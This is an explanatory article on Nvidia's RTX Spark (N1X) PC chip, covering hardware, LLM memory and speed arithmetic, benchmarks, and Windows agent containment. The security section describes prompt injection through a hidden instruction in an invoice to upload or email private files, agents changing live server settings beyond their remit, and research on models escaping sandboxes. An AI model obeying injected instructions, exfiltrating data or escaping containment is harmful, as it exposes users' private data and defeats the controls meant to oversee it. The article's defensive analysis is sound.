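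Sharing memory also avoids time spent copying data and leaves software developers less to manage. On a PC with a separate graphics card, programs usually copy data from the processor's memory to the card's and back. In the GB10, both dies work on the same data, and the hardware ensures that neither uses an outdated copy from a cache.

But the processor and the graphics also compete for the same memory. When Chips and Cheese had the graphics read 231 GB/s, the processor's wait for data rose from 113 nanoseconds to more than 350. Running a large model while compiling a program, for instance, may slow both down. The processor cores also could not use the full bandwidth by themselves, because the designers built the wide connection for the graphics. Strix Halo behaves similarly.

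### From GB10 to N1X

Nvidia's specifications for the desktop version of the N1X match those of the GB10, the chip in the DGX Spark, in processor cores, CUDA cores, maximum memory and power. Notebookcheck's *Nvidia N1X far behind Apple M5 Max* called the two chips practically identical on paper, and Timm wrote in *RTX Spark (N1X) im Test* that the N1X was not as new as it seemed. According to Wccftech, N1X is an internal name for the GB10.

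Huang's 2025 remark about the N1 and the DGX Spark also suggests a link, though Nvidia does not mention the GB10 in its specifications for RTX Spark. The N1X is probably the GB10 design with different settings, software and surrounding parts.

| | DGX Spark (GB10) | RTX Spark (N1X) |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | DGX OS, a version of Ubuntu Linux | Windows 11 |
| Memory speed | 8.533 billion transfers per second | 9.4 billion or more in the Asus models |
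| Chip power | 140 watts | 45 to 80 watts in laptops, 140 watts in desktops |
| Fast networking | ConnectX-7 card | None in Nvidia's specifications |

**Operating system.** Moving to Windows took the most work, as the long effort on drivers and anti-cheat software showed. The GB10 already had some of what Windows needs. The slides list support for a TPM, the security component that Windows 11 requires, and for ray tracing and DLSS, which are used in games. AI developers have little use for most of these features on a Linux machine. Their inclusion, together with the 2023 reports of an Nvidia PC processor, suggests that the designers had a Windows PC in mind from early on, even though the DGX Spark reached buyers first. Notebookcheck reported that Nvidia neither confirmed nor ruled out Linux on RTX Spark at the launch.

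**Power.** The table lists thermal design power, the heat that a computer's cooling must be able to remove during sustained work. A laptop maker can choose a value between 45 and 80 watts, so two laptops with the same chip may differ in speed. The processor and graphics share that allowance. Sohail gives 110 watts for Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra, above Nvidia's range, but that figure may include more of the laptop than the chip. HotHardware expected the chip to draw much more than its rating in short bursts, and cited an earlier leak that mentioned a 245-watt power supply.

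**Networking.** The DGX Spark has a ConnectX-7, a data-center network card that lets an owner link two machines to run models of up to 405 billion parameters. Nvidia's limit for one machine is 200 billion. The card is separate from the GB10 and connects to it through PCIe, so a PC maker can leave the card out without changing the chip. The card also uses part of the 100 watts that the DGX Spark reserves for components other than the GB10.

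**Displays.** The GB10 can drive four monitors, three through DisplayPort and one through HDMI. Nvidia lists both connections for the N1X too. The N1X adds G-Sync, which matches the screen's refresh rate to the graphics frame rate, and Nvidia's regular drivers for games and creative programs. It also moves to DLSS 5, from DLSS 4 in the GB10 slides.

The N1X might also contain a neural processing unit (NPU), a small block that runs light AI tasks on little power. Most new laptop chips have one. *RTX Spark N1X GPU规模 最多6144个CUDA核心* (吕, 2026) reports that Nvidia's Windows driver from July has an entry for an "NVIDIA NPU", but neither the GB10 slides nor Nvidia's specifications for the N1X list one. The driver entry alone does not prove that the chip has an NPU or that programs can use it.

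### The versions on sale

Nvidia sells the N1X in two configurations for laptops and one for desktops.

| Version | Processor cores | CUDA cores | Memory | Chip power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laptop, full | 20 | 6,144 | Up to 128GB | 45 to 80 watts |
| Laptop, reduced | 18 | 5,120 | Up to 64GB | 45 to 80 watts |
| Desktop | 20 | 6,144 | Up to 128GB | 140 watts |

Le Comptoir du Hardware's *RTX Spark : NVIDIA précise les deux variantes du N1X* (2026) lists two variants, or three counting the desktop version separately. The desktop chip has the same cores as the full laptop chip, so the main difference is power. This can matter a great deal to a buyer, since the desktop chip's power allowance is at least 75 percent higher than that of any laptop within Nvidia's power range.

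The reduced version has one-sixth fewer CUDA cores and two fewer processor cores. It probably uses the same two dies with some parts switched off, as chipmakers often do to sell dies with small defects. HotHardware had reported a rumor that the 18 processor cores would include nine of each type.

In early September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's RTX Spark N1X launches in October for laptops and desktops* reported that the reduced version would have 24 to 32GB of memory and the full version 24 to 128GB. Nvidia's specifications now allow the reduced version up to 64GB. Timm reports that Nvidia now offers the DGX Spark with 64GB as well as the original 128GB, because memory has become so expensive.

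Nvidia's specifications do not include the plain N1. Notebookcheck described it in June as having 10 or 12 processor cores and 2,048 to 2,560 CUDA cores. That would give it at most about 40 percent of the full N1X's graphics hardware and, at the same clock speed, a peak of around 400 trillion FP4 calculations per second with sparsity, or 200 trillion without.

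## How large and how fast are the AI models it can run?

A language model first reads the prompt, which includes the user's question and any accompanying documents, code or earlier conversation. It then writes the answer one token at a time. Computing power limits how fast it reads, and memory bandwidth limits how fast it writes, so a machine can be fast at one and slow at the other.

The graphics hardware processes a prompt faster than it writes a reply because it can reuse more of what it fetches from memory. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the hardware can fetch a group of parameters once and apply it to hundreds or thousands of tokens. When writing, the model needs each token before it can work out the next, so the hardware has to fetch the parameters again for each new token. It does only a couple of calculations with each parameter and spends most of its time waiting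 for memory.

### How much memory a model needs

The memory needed is roughly the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes that each one takes up, plus a store for the context:

memory ≈ parameters × bytes per parameter + context store

New models are commonly released with 16-bit parameters. Each parameter takes two bytes, so a model with 70 billion parameters needs 140GB of memory, more than any RTX Spark machine has. Quantization stores each parameter in fewer bits. At four bits, or half a byte, the same model needs 35GB.

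The context store, or key-value cache, saves the model from processing the whole text again for each new token. Every layer of the model keeps two lists of numbers for each token so far. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B has 80 layers and lists of 1,024 numbers, normally at two bytes each:

80 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes ≈ 0.33MB per token

A prompt of 8,192 tokens, or about 6,000 words, adds 2.7GB of memory use. The longest text this model accepts, 131,072 tokens, adds 43GB, which is more than the model itself takes at four bits.

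### How fast it can write

The ceiling on writing speed is the memory bandwidth divided by the data the chip has to fetch for each token. RTX Spark has a bandwidth of about 300 GB/s. A "dense" model uses all of its parameters for every token, so for 70 billion parameters at four bits the ceiling is:

300 GB/s ÷ 35GB per token ≈ 8.6 tokens per second

Tom's Hardware equates 32,768 tokens with about 25,000 words, so 8.6 tokens per second is six or seven words per second, a little faster than most people read. But many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer, and 5,000 tokens of reasoning would take almost ten minutes at this speed.

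OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open model from August 2025, needs far less data per token because it is a "mixture of experts". Each of its layers contains 128 small networks, the experts, and uses only four of them for any one token. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* (2025), a comparison on a personal blog, lists 117 billion parameters in total, 5.1 billion in use per token, and a size of 65GB. If every parameter took exactly four bits, the calculation would be:

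5.1 billion parameters × 0.5 bytes ≈ 2.6GB per token

300 GB/s ÷ 2.6GB per token ≈ 115 tokens per second

The mixture-of-experts model has more parameters than the dense one and needs nearly twice the memory, but the upper limit on its speed is 13 times as high. The whole model has to stay in memory because the next token may need different experts. This design suits RTX Spark, which has a lot of memory but not much bandwidth.

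The real ceiling is about 60 tokens per second rather than 115, because not all of the model is stored at four bits. OpenAI shortened only the experts' parameters, to slightly more than four bits each, and left the rest at 16 bits, so the model takes up 65GB instead of the 58.5GB that 117 billion parameters would need at four bits. The model uses most of the 16-bit parameters for every token, which raises the data read per token to about 5GB. Some versions for PCs shorten these parameters to eight bits, which raises the ceiling to about 85 tokens per second.

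Software can partly overcome this ceiling. Nvidia worked with the developers of llama.cpp, a free program for running models on PCs, to add multi-token prediction. A small draft model proposes several tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass, much as it reads a prompt. Fetching the parameters once can then yield several tokens. The gain depends on how many guesses are right.

### DGX Spark tests from 2025

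The DGX Spark has almost the same chip as the RTX Spark machines and about 10 percent less bandwidth, so its results are a useful baseline. The most complete sets of results come from Nvidia and from Ollama's *NVIDIA DGX Spark performance*. Ollama is a program that makes it easier to download and run models. In Ollama's tests, each model summarized the opening of *A Tale of Two Cities* ten times. Nvidia's tests used 2,048-token prompts and 128-token answers.

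Two more results use SGLang, a program for serving models to many users. LMSYS's *Optimizing GPT-OSS on NVIDIA DGX Spark* (2025) gives the speed owners can expect from the smaller gpt-oss model, and *Inference best results on Spark*, a thread on Nvidia's developer forum, gives one owner's result for the larger one.

| Model | Precision | Software | Reading (tokens per second) | Writing (tokens per second) | Source |
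|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | NVFP4 | TensorRT-LLM | 10,257 | 38.7 | Nvidia |
| Gemma 3 12B | Q4_K_M | Ollama | 1,894 | 24.3 | Ollama |
| Qwen3 14B | NVFP4 | TensorRT-LLM | 5,929 | 22.7 | Nvidia |
| gpt-oss-20b | MXFP4 | llama.cpp | 3,670 | 82.7 | Nvidia |
| gpt-oss-20b | MXFP4 | Ollama | 3,224 | 58.3 | Ollama |
| gpt-oss-20b | Not stated | SGLang | Not stated | About 70 | LMSYS |
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | llama.cpp | 1,725 | 55.4 | Nvidia |
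| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | Ollama | 1,169 | 41.1 | Ollama |
| gpt-oss-120b | MXFP4 | SGLang | Not stated | 52 | *Inference best results on Spark* |

The number before the "B" in a model's name is roughly how many billions of parameters the model has. All three precisions in the table use between four and five bits per parameter. TensorRT-LLM is Nvidia's software for running models.

The writing speeds fit the rule well. Qwen3 14B takes up about 8GB at this precision, so its ceiling on the DGX Spark is about 33 tokens per second. It reaches about two-thirds of that in tests, and Gemma 3 12B reaches a similar share of its own ceiling. The mixture-of-experts models are the fastest, and gpt-oss-120b is faster than models a tenth of its size.

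The reading speeds give an idea of how much of the advertised petaflop an owner actually gets. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token:

8 billion parameters × 2 calculations × 10,257 tokens per second ≈ 164 trillion calculations per second

This is about a third of the chip's four-bit peak without sparsity and about a sixth of the petaflop. Qwen3 14B reaches almost the same figure, and the other models in the table are well below it.

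A mixture-of-experts model loses much of its advantage when processing a prompt. The tokens in a prompt use different experts, so the hardware has to fetch nearly all of them, and each expert processes only a small share of the prompt. In Nvidia's tests, gpt-oss-120b processed prompts less than a third as fast as Qwen3 14B, although it uses about a third as many parameters per token. The two tests also used different software, which may account for some of the gap.

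Software changes alone raised gpt-oss-120b's writing speed from 41 to 55 tokens per second, so a small difference between machines in separate tests is weak evidence that one is faster. LMSYS (2025), the group behind SGLang, warned that software for the DGX Spark was at an early stage. It ran gpt-oss-120b and Llama 3.1 70B on the machine but thought models that large were suitable only for prototypes and experiments. It thought the DGX Spark worked best with smaller models that answer several requests at once.

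### RTX Spark tests from autumn 2026

Reviewers rated the first laptops highly for local AI. *We test the RTX Spark Superchip in Microsoft's Surface Laptop Ultra* (Tom's Hardware) found the platform impressive in local AI but less so in games. Chiappetta (2026), in *NVIDIA RTX Spark N1X Laptop Benchmarks*, called the platform's AI and graphics performance "class-leading".

The most detailed speed measurements are for mini PCs. The test site StorageReview ran Qwen3.8 27B, a dense model by Alibaba, on two of them and on two rival desktops. Voltgrid News' *Qwen3.8 27B Under $6,000* (2026) compiles the results. All the machines used llama.cpp and the Q4_K_M format, which averages a little under five bits per parameter, so the parameters occupy about 16GB.

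| Machine | Graphics hardware | System and software | One request (tokens per second) | Eight requests (tokens per second in total) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asus ProArt GR1X | RTX Spark | Windows 11 on Arm, CUDA | 13.1 | 40.0 |
| MSI EdgeMesa N | RTX Spark | Windows 11 on Arm, CUDA | 13.0 | 39.8 |
| Dell Pro Precision, 64GB | GB10 | DGX OS, CUDA | 11.0 | 35.3 |
| Corsair FlexPrime V20C | Intel Arc Pro B70 card | Ubuntu Linux, SYCL | 19.8 | 35.4 |

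A bandwidth of 300 GB/s limits this model to about 19 tokens per second, and the RTX Spark machines reach about 70 percent of that. They are 19 percent faster than the Dell but have only 10 percent more bandwidth. Test conditions may explain the rest of the lead. The Dell and the Corsair were tested with prompts of 8,192 tokens, but StorageReview did not publish the prompt length for the two Windows machines, and a shorter prompt would let them generate text slightly faster.

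The Corsair has a separate graphics card with twice the bandwidth, and it answers a single user about 50 percent faster than RTX Spark. With eight requests at once, the RTX Spark machines are faster, because computing power matters more when the hardware can use each parameter it fetches for all eight answers. Their total speed rises to three times the single-user speed of 13 tokens per second, but each of the eight users gets only 5. The total is relevant to an agent that works on parts of a job in parallel, while the single-user speed is the relevant figure for someone waiting for one answer.

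A laptop should generate text at nearly the same speed as these mini PCs if its memory runs at the same rate. It will probably process prompts more slowly, because its chip has a smaller power allowance than the desktop version. *W pełni lokalne AI do firmy* (Łysoń, 2026), the Polish site CHIP's test of an office agent, ran the same Qwen model through llama.cpp on an Asus ProArt P16 with 128GB of memory, using the laptop's fastest and noisiest power setting.

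DGX Spark results suggest that an RTX Spark machine would generate 45 to 61 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120b, depending on the software. This estimate assumes that generation speed is proportional to memory bandwidth.

### Apple, AMD and separate graphics cards

Memory bandwidth gives a rough ranking of how fast RTX Spark and its closest rivals can generate text. The table's figures for RTX Spark, AMD and Apple come from Łysoń (2026), *Test ASUS ProArt GR1X. Komputer przyszłości, którego dziś prawie nikt nie potrzebuje*. The last two columns show calculated maximum speeds, and real speeds will be lower.

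| Chip | Memory bandwidth | Dense 70B model, 35GB (tokens per second) | Qwen3.8 27B, 16GB (tokens per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple M5 Max | 614 GB/s | 17.5 | 38 |
| RTX Spark | 300 GB/s | 8.6 | 19 |
| DGX Spark | 273 GB/s | 7.8 | 17 |
| AMD Ryzen AI Max+ 395 | 256 GB/s | 7.3 | 16 |

All four can have 128GB of shared memory, so they can fit the same models. The M5 Max has a clear advantage in generating text because it has twice the memory bandwidth of RTX Spark. Apple and AMD machines don't run Nvidia's CUDA, since both companies have their own AI software. Łysoń considers RTX Spark the more natural choice for developers who already depend on Nvidia's tools.

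The DGX Spark has only slightly more bandwidth than AMD's chip, but its lead in practice was often larger. Tom's Hardware found that it processed prompts much faster, thanks to its greater computing power, and generally generated text faster too. In its tests, the two machines used about the same energy to generate 4,096 tokens with gpt-oss-20b when the context was empty. At the longest contexts, the AMD machine took twice as long and used twice as much energy per token as the DGX Spark.

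Long contexts slow down text generation on any machine, because the hardware has to read the stored context as well as the model's parameters for each new token. *NVIDIA DGX Spark vs Mac Studio vs RTX-4080* mentions a test in which a Mac Studio, Apple's small desktop, fell from 34 tokens per second to 6 with gpt-oss-120b as the context grew. A speed measured with a short prompt is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will perform after an hour of work on many documents.

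A desktop RTX 5070 has higher bandwidth than RTX Spark, so it is faster for models that fit on the card. The ceiling for Qwen3 14B is about 80 tokens per second on the RTX 5070, compared with 36 on RTX Spark. But *Laptop nowej generacji?* (Łysoń, 2026) puts the graphics memory of powerful laptops at 16GB, or 24GB at most, which is too little for a dense 70-billion-parameter model at four bits.

In the blog's test, gpt-oss-120b was too large for an RTX 4080 card's memory, so only 22 percent of the model ran on the card and the processor ran the rest. The PC generated 12 tokens per second, compared with 41 on the DGX Spark. The gap was smaller for reading the prompt, at 969 tokens per second compared with 1,159. So the owner of a fast graphics card gains most from RTX Spark's large memory when the model generates long responses.

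### Image generation

Image models refine a whole picture at once in repeated passes, so computing power matters more to them than bandwidth. In *I tested NVIDIA’s RTX Spark in an ASUS mini PC*, Hunt and Bowden (2026) measured the effect of a desktop's higher wattage and better cooling. Image generation ran nearly 22 percent faster, presumably compared with an RTX Spark laptop. If so, the gain is modest, since the desktop chip's power limit is at least 75 percent higher.

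ITPro's *The Asus Ascent GX10 is a MiniPC with supercomputer ambitions* reports an informal test of the GB10, in which image tasks took 216 seconds on Asus's version of the DGX Spark and more than 400 on a Framework desktop with 32GB of memory. ITPro also ran Flux.1-dev, an image model with 12 billion parameters, at 16-bit precision on the Asus machine, which used 35GB of memory. If the timed tasks also used that model, it would not have fit in the Framework's memory, and the difference in times would reflect memory capacity as much as chip speed.

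### What fits in each memory size

Nvidia's claim that the chip can run 120-billion-parameter models applies only to the most expensive versions. In October, Łysoń found laptops with 32GB, 64GB and 128GB of memory in Polish shops. The 32GB model had the reduced version of the chip. Nvidia's September specifications also allowed for 24GB.

The estimates below assume that Windows and open programs need about 8GB. The graphics hardware may get somewhat less than the remainder because, as Łysoń points out, Windows divides the memory into areas for the processor and the graphics.

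| Memory | Left for AI | What fits at about four bits |
|---|---|---|
| 24GB | 16GB | gpt-oss-20b (about 14GB) with a short context; Qwen3.8 27B is too large in practice |
| 32GB | 24GB | Qwen3.8 27B (about 16GB) with room for context |
| 64GB | 56GB | A dense 70-billion-parameter model (35GB) |
| 128GB | 120GB | gpt-oss-120b (65GB), or at most about 200 billion parameters |

A 64GB machine has slightly too little memory to run gpt-oss-120b. StorageReview had 58.8GB available on the 64GB Dell with the GB10, which runs Linux, according to Voltgrid News. Models that fit in that memory ran as fast as they did on the 128GB version, so extra memory allows larger models and longer contexts but does not speed up a model that already fits.

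The machines with less memory can't hold the models that suit the chip best. A 32GB machine can run Qwen3.8 27B, but slowly, because it is a dense model. An ordinary laptop with 24GB of graphics memory can hold the same model and read it from memory faster. The mixture-of-experts model that does fit in 32GB, gpt-oss-20b, also fits in 16GB of graphics memory.

Owners cannot get around the limit by connecting two PCs with Nvidia's Personal AI Router, the program Łysoń used to manage the model. The router can send requests to several computers, but each request runs on one machine and has to fit in that machine's memory.

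### A million tokens of context

Nvidia says RTX Spark can run models of 120 billion parameters with a context of 1 million tokens, and Notebookcheck repeats the claim for Asus's mini PC. A million tokens is about 760,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. Whether that much context fits in memory depends on the model. A model that stores context the way Llama 3.1 70B does would need 328GB for it, which is more than RTX Spark can hold.

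The store of gpt-oss-120b is much smaller. Half of its 36 layers look back only 128 tokens, so only the other 18 need a store that keeps growing, and their lists have 512 numbers each:

18 layers × 2 lists × 512 numbers × 2 bytes × 1 million tokens ≈ 37GB

Adding the 65GB for the parameters brings the total to 102GB, which would fit in a 128GB machine and leave 26GB for Windows and everything else. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120b for at most 131,072 tokens, so the calculation shows only that a model of this size and type could fit. In terms of memory, Nvidia's claim is credible for models with a similarly small store.

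Reading such a prompt is the harder part. At the DGX Spark's 1,725 tokens per second, a million tokens would take just under ten minutes, and at Ollama's 1,169 more than 14. Both speeds come from short prompts, however. In its 18 full layers the model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of the prompt quadruples this part of the work. At a million tokens, the comparisons alone come to about 147,000 trillion calculations. The chip's peak at 16 bits is roughly 125 trillion per second:

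147,000 trillion ÷ 125 trillion per second ≈ 1,180 seconds, or about 20 minutes

The whole prompt would therefore take at least half an hour. If the hardware reached only a third of its peak, as in Nvidia's best reading tests, the prompt would take more than an hour, and longer still on a laptop. Models built for very long texts would finish sooner because they make full comparisons in fewer layers. The program can also keep the store in memory, so it doesn't have to reread all the documents to answer a second question about them.

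Generating text would also be slow. For each token, the chip would have to read the 37GB store and about 5GB of parameters, which limits it to about 7 tokens per second. The speeds measured by Nvidia and StorageReview don't apply to the claimed context, because their test prompts had at most 8,192 tokens where the length is known, less than a hundredth as many.

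## How do Windows and OpenShell restrain AI agents on the PC?

An AI agent uses a language model to open files, run code and send email. Nvidia wants owners of RTX Spark machines to run agents on the same computer that holds their tax returns and private messages. In its June press release, Nvidia conceded that people could not yet do this securely and privately on their main PCs, and that this had limited the adoption of agents. Microsoft and Nvidia hope to change that with new protections in Windows and with OpenShell, which relies on those protections.

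### Why an agent is a risk

An ordinary Windows program usually runs with the permissions of the person who started it. A word processor can therefore read almost any document its user can, but its developers decided in advance what it does. An agent often has a model write new code for each request, and usually nobody reviews that code before it runs. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026), a post for the Build conference, cites this as a reason not to give an agent the full permissions of the user's session.

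An AI agent can cause harm even when no one is attacking it. *Microsoft Execution Containers* (2026), a Microsoft post from October, gives the example of a coding agent told to update a website. The agent may need to read the live server's settings to understand how the site runs. Changing them might also be the fastest way to finish the job, but it could break the site. The developer never meant to allow that change, but an agent with the developer's permissions can make it.

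An attacker can also mislead an agent on purpose through prompt injection, which means putting instructions into text the agent is likely to read, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. The model receives the user's request and this text as one stream of tokens, so it may follow the attacker's instructions. The attack does the most damage when the agent can both read private data and send data elsewhere, and many useful tasks require both.

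Running the model locally keeps the prompt off a cloud provider's servers, but a misled agent can still delete a file or email it to a stranger.

### What Microsoft added to Windows

Nvidia's press release sums up the new Windows functions as identity, containment, policy and end-to-end security. Most of the restraint comes from containment, which is provided by Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), software that confines a program to the files and network addresses on a list. A developer or a company's IT department writes the list, and MXC converts it into the operating system's own controls. Neither the agent nor the code it generates can add to the list. *Microsoft’s AI-Powered Windows Strategy* (Millward, 2026) explains that a developer can confine a whole agent, or only a plug-in or the code that the model writes.

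At Build, Microsoft described two kinds of container for the first release:

- Process isolation puts a piece of code in a restricted process within the user's own environment. It adds little delay, so it suits coding agents, which run many short programs. GitHub Copilot's command-line agent was an early adopter.
- Session isolation gives the agent a separate Windows session with its own user account. The agent cannot reach the user's desktop, clipboard, keyboard or mouse, so it cannot put up a fake window or type into the user's programs. Microsoft limited the first release to sessions without an interactive desktop. An agent that works by clicking through ordinary programs would need a later version.

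The separate account also gives the agent an identity. Windows records the agent's actions under that account, so a log can show whether the person or the agent deleted a file. Companies can give the agent an identity from Entra, Microsoft's sign-in service for organizations. When an agent runs in the user's own session, Windows can tag the processes the agent starts, according to Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows*.

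Policy controls are mainly for companies. Microsoft plans to let IT staff use two management services, Intune and Agent 365, to require a container and set its rules on all of a company's PCs. Home users have no IT department, so they depend on the limits the agent's developer chose or on rules set in OpenShell.

End-to-end security is the vaguest of the four terms. It presumably covers older protections such as Secure Boot, which checks the system software at startup, along with Defender, Microsoft's antivirus program. Defender now also looks for prompt injection, but Microsoft's post doesn't include a detection rate for these attacks.

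### What OpenShell adds

OpenShell is an open-source program that runs an agent in a sandbox, a closed-off area with limited access to the rest of the computer. Nvidia compares it to a browser tab, where a website normally cannot read the other tabs or the files on the disk. The user or developer writes a policy file, and OpenShell checks each action against it. Nvidia's documentation for version 0.1.7 describes four layers of protection.

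| Layer | What OpenShell does | Can the rules change while the agent runs? |
|---|---|---|
| Files | Blocks reading and writing outside the permitted folders | No |
| Network | Blocks connections to addresses that the policy does not list | Yes |
| Processes | Blocks attempts to gain administrator rights or make dangerous system calls | No |
| Credentials | Releases passwords and access keys only to approved services | Yes, with some exceptions |

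OpenShell's credentials layer gives the agent only a placeholder key and swaps in the real one when the agent contacts an approved service. The agent never holds the real key, so it can't reveal it if misled.

This documentation mostly describes Linux, where OpenShell relies on two features of the kernel, the core of the operating system: Landlock for files and seccomp for system calls. On Windows, Nvidia built OpenShell on MXC. OpenShell adds rules and makes setup easier, but it is not an independent second barrier, so a flaw in MXC could weaken OpenShell too. Huang acknowledged this dependence at Microsoft's Windows event on October 7, saying the new way of building agents would be a "nonstarter" without MXC.

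In June, Nvidia also promised that OpenShell would send each query to a local or cloud model according to the user's privacy settings and would disguise personal information in queries sent to the cloud.

The first promise has changed. An earlier edition of Nvidia's documentation listed a layer that redirected an agent's model requests to services under the user's control. The list for version 0.1.7 replaces it with the credentials layer, and network rules now restrict which model providers an agent can reach. Those rules can block a forbidden provider, but Nvidia has separate software for picking the best permitted model for each query. Its Personal AI Router left beta the week the laptops went on sale, according to Nvidia's post *NVIDIA RTX Spark Windows 11 laptops launch on Friday, Oct. 16*. Another program, NeMo Switchyard, can send queries to small, cheap models and use larger ones when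 necessary.

The overview of version 0.1.7 does not list disguising personal information among OpenShell's protections. Even when software replaces the names and account numbers in a letter, the remaining dates, amounts and circumstances may still identify the writer.

### One request, step by step

Suppose that a freelancer asks OpenClaw, an agent running in OpenShell on an RTX Spark laptop, to "find last year's invoices and email a summary" to an accountant. If everything works as Microsoft and Nvidia describe, the request goes through these steps:

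1. The freelancer has already approved a policy. The agent may read the invoice folder, write to one working folder, and contact the local model and the mail service. Everything else is off limits.
2. Windows starts the agent in a container and records its actions separately from the freelancer's.
3. The model writes a short program to search for the invoices. If that program tries to open a neighboring folder of medical records, MXC refuses. The agent can then explain that it lacks permission, ask for it, or try a safe alternative.
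4. The agent passes the text of the invoices to the model. With a local model, the text stays on the laptop. At the 13 tokens per second that StorageReview measured with Qwen3.8 27B, a 300-token summary would take about 23 seconds to write. If the policy also allowed a cloud model, OpenShell would disguise the clients' names at this point, provided that Nvidia has delivered the function.
5. One invoice contains a hidden instruction to upload the whole folder to an unknown server. Defender may recognize the attack. If it doesn't, and the agent obeys, the network rules block the upload because the server is not on the list.
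6. The agent contacts the mail service with its placeholder, and OpenShell supplies the real key. The agent's developer can require a person to confirm sensitive actions, in which case the freelancer sees the message before it goes out.

The last step is the weakest. The agent needs the mail service to do its job, so that service has to be on the list of permitted servers. If the hidden instruction had been to email the folder to a stranger, a rule that only restricts servers would not have stopped it, and the freelancer would have had to notice the wrong address. People who confirm dozens of such messages a day are likely to read them less carefully. None of these layers checks whether the agent added up the invoices correctly.

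### What had shipped by December 2026

OpenClaw and Hermes Agent are the two agents Nvidia promoted most in June. Both are open-source programs that can run continuously and work through tasks for their owner. OpenClaw's creator approached Microsoft informally about working together, according to Petri's *How Microsoft Execution Containers Define Boundaries for AI Agents*. Microsoft then helped build a native Windows app for OpenClaw, which was a practical test case for MXC. By Build, OpenClaw's main components ran in Microsoft's containers.

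On October 9, Millward listed Hermes Agent, from Nous Research, among the agents whose support for MXC was still to come. A few days later, Nvidia's launch post included Hermes in a list of "new and upcoming" updates that improve security with OpenShell and MXC. The Hermes update may have come out in between, or it may still have been upcoming.

Millward also lists OpenAI's Codex, GitHub Copilot, Replit, LM Studio and OpenShell itself as already supporting MXC. Manus, Perplexity and Anthropic's Claude Code were among those to follow. In *NVIDIA Local AI Systems Give America Private, Secure Access*, Delgado (2026) announced on December 1 that Perplexity's Windows app would get OpenShell in beta later that week. Delgado also named ServiceNow's Arc, a desktop agent for businesses, as built on OpenShell from the start.

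| Function | Latest known status |
|---|---|
| MXC on Windows 11 | Generally available since October |
| Defender's detection of prompt injection | Available to all Windows users, according to Microsoft in June |
| Entra identities that separate agents from users | "Soon", as of October |
| Intune and Agent 365 control of agents on the PC | "Soon", as of October |
| Stronger containers based on virtual machines | Planned, as of October |
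| OpenShell on Windows | Supports MXC; version 0.1.7 |
| OpenShell in Perplexity's Windows app | Beta due in the first week of December |

The controls for companies are behind schedule or close to it. At Build, Microsoft promised a July preview of the link between MXC and Agent 365, and three months after that date it still described the finished controls as coming soon. The container itself, which matters most to home users, went from early preview to general release in about four months.

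### Whether it needs RTX Spark

None of these protections depends on Nvidia's chip. MXC is part of Microsoft's plans for Windows 11 in general, and developers can use the same rules on macOS and Linux. Microsoft was testing an "agent workspace" in a private preview in 2025, before Nvidia announced RTX Spark.

In spring 2026, Nvidia's *Support Matrix* listed full OpenShell support for Linux and for Macs with Apple's own chips, but only experimental support for Windows. The Windows version ran through WSL 2, Microsoft's system for running Linux inside Windows, and only on x86 processors, so it would not have worked on an RTX Spark laptop. The version built on MXC works on these laptops. In September, Nvidia made OpenShell part of a wider Open Agent Safety Platform that also covers the hardware and robots that run agents.

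The chip itself provides the memory and graphics hardware to run a fairly large model alongside the agent. On a less powerful PC, the same container can hold an agent that uses a small local model or a cloud service, but the cloud service would involve sending the invoices in the example off the machine.

### Tests and outside views

Reviewers have tested AI agents on the new machines. Creative Bloq's *I used Nvidia RTX Spark's AI agent to run Blender* describes using an agent to operate a 3D program, and Łysoń tried an office agent on an Asus laptop with the model running locally. These tests can show whether an agent does useful work. A tester has to attack the containers, for instance with misleading documents or code that tries to escape, to find out whether they can confine an agent.

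Microsoft's Build post, Nvidia's press release and the OpenShell overview describe how the protections should work but contain no results from such attacks. InfoQ's *Windows Platform Security and the Race to Secure AI Agents* (2026) likewise sets out Microsoft's argument that containment, identity and management belong in the operating system. The argument is good, since an agent that has gone wrong cannot be trusted to enforce its own limits, but a sound design can still have faults in its code.

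Microsoft's Build post cites research showing that language models are getting better at escaping from sandboxes. This is a particular concern for process isolation, because the confined code still shares the core of Windows with everything else on the PC, and a single flaw there may be enough to let it out. Microsoft therefore plans "micro-VMs", small virtual machines that the processor's hardware helps to keep apart. It recommends them for agents that process sensitive data or run untrusted code. An agent that reads a freelancer's invoices, for example, processes sensitive data, but micro-VMs were still only planned in October.

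Nvidia's guide to running a coding agent in OpenShell warns that isolation "cannot eliminate all risk". The guide is written for readers who are comfortable with the Linux command line and understand Docker, a program for managing containers. The new Windows apps should spare owners most of this setup, but an owner who never looks at the policy file is trusting the app's developers to have chosen sensible limits.

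## Which Windows programs and games run on an Arm processor?

Most Windows programs run on an Arm PC, but some do not, despite Huang's claim on stage. Some programs have a native version, which is built for Arm and runs directly on the processor. Many others exist only for x86, and Prism translates them as they run. The rest, including Call of Duty, do not work, usually because they depend on a driver that their developer has built only for x86. A driver is software that connects a program or device to the core of Windows.

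### How Prism translates a program

An x86 chip can add a number to a value in memory with one instruction, while an Arm chip needs separate instructions to load the value, add to it and store the result. Prism converts x86 code into Arm instructions one block at a time. When a program first reaches a block, Prism compiles it, optimizes the Arm instructions and runs them.

Windows then saves the translated block for reuse. Microsoft says it stores translations separately for each module, a file of code that several programs may share, so one program's translations can speed up the first start of another. BlackBerry (2019) analyzed the older translator in Windows 10, which worked in a similar way, and found that saving the code removed much of the delay. That translator handled only 32-bit programs, but Windows 11 also translates 64-bit ones, which include nearly all recent games and professional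 software.

Prism presents each program with a virtual x86 processor, and many programs check its features before they start. For a long time this virtual processor lacked AVX and AVX2, instructions that do the same arithmetic on several numbers at once and that creative programs and games use heavily. Microsoft added them in December 2025, according to *Windows on Arm runs more apps and games with new Prism update* (Sweetgall, 2025). The installer of Ableton Live 12, a music program, had previously stopped with a system requirements error, but after the update the program installed and ran. All Arm PCs with a recent version of Windows 11 received the update, so a program that fails today may work on the same machine after a later update.

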